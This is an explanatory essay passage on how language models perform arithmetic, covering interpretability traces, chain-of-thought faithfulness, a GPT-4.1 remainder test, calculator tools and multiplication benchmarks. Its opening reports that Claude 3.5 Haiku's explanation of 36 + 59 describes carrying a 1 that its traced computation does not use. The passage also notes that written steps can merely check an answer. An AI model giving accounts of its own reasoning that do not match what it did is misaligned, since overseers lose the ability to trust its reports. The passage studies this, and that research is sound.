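The best-studied example gives little reason to trust a model's own explanation of how it got 8. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59 included carrying the 1, but neither of the two routes traced in the model includes that step.

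The mismatch is not very surprising. A model produces its explanation in new forward passes, after it has given the answer. Attention lets it read vectors left over from the earlier calculation, so an accurate report is possible. But training text contains many explanations by people of how to carry a 1 and almost nothing about how a particular network adds, so a model that learns to continue such text will tend to give the human explanation, whichever method it has used.

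The same applies if a model claims to have "looked up" 24 ÷ 3 or to know it by heart, since this is what most adults would say about the problem. Suppose we think there is a 30 percent chance that the model stores this fact, and that it would claim to have looked it up 80 percent of the time in either case. After hearing the claim, the chance is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.3

or exactly what it was before. The claim would become evidence only if models that store the fact made it more often than models that don't. Researchers could look for such a link by disabling the components that produce the 8 through one route, and checking whether the explanation changes along with the mechanism.

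Written steps deserve more trust when they come before the answer, because later tokens can depend on them, but this order doesn't guarantee that they produced the answer. Suppose a model writes "3 × 8 = 24, so 24 ÷ 3 = 8". It must have found the 8 before writing it in the multiplication, so the equation only checks the answer. If the model instead writes 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 24 and counts eight numbers, those steps could be the source of the answer.

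### What users see

The blog post *Does 1025 modulo 57 equal 59?* asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, for the remainder when 1025 is divided by 57. The model was told to reply with only the number, so it could not write out steps first. It gave 59 a probability of 53 percent and 58 a probability of 46 percent. Both are impossible, because a remainder has to be smaller than the divisor. The correct answer is 56, since 17 × 57 = 969 and 1025 − 969 = 56.

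In the post's tests of every number from 970 to 1025, GPT-4.1's most likely answer was usually within 3 of the correct one. The post compares this with the route in Claude that estimates the size of a sum. The comparison is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is anecdotal and covers only one divisor, and nobody traced the calculation inside GPT-4.1. The problem is also harder than 24 ÷ 3 because it takes a division, then a multiplication, then a subtraction, with each step using the previous result. A model that first wrote "17 × 57 = 969" would only have to subtract.

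Many current systems write such steps before they answer. Reasoning models generate a long stretch of working, which an app may hide or summarise. Some systems can also use a calculator or run code. The model writes a request such as "9876 / 12", a separate program does the division, and the model copies the result, 823, into its reply. The model still has to choose the right operation and numbers, but it doesn't have to do the division itself.

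These systems have made some familiar claims about arithmetic out of date. According to the University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, an article about the work by Bai and colleagues, even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication. But in the June 2026 update of *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. The test consists of seven multiplications, each given five times, that range from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789 and include 1,234 × 5,678.

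Such a score doesn't show whether the model answered immediately, worked through hidden steps or used a calculator. Bai and colleagues suggest that proprietary models that can multiply long numbers may rely on tools. A user who types 24 ÷ 3 into a chat app and sees only "8" can't tell whether the model produced it in one pass. To study the immediate answer, researchers have to turn off reasoning and tools, or give an open model a prompt that ends in "=" and examine the next token.
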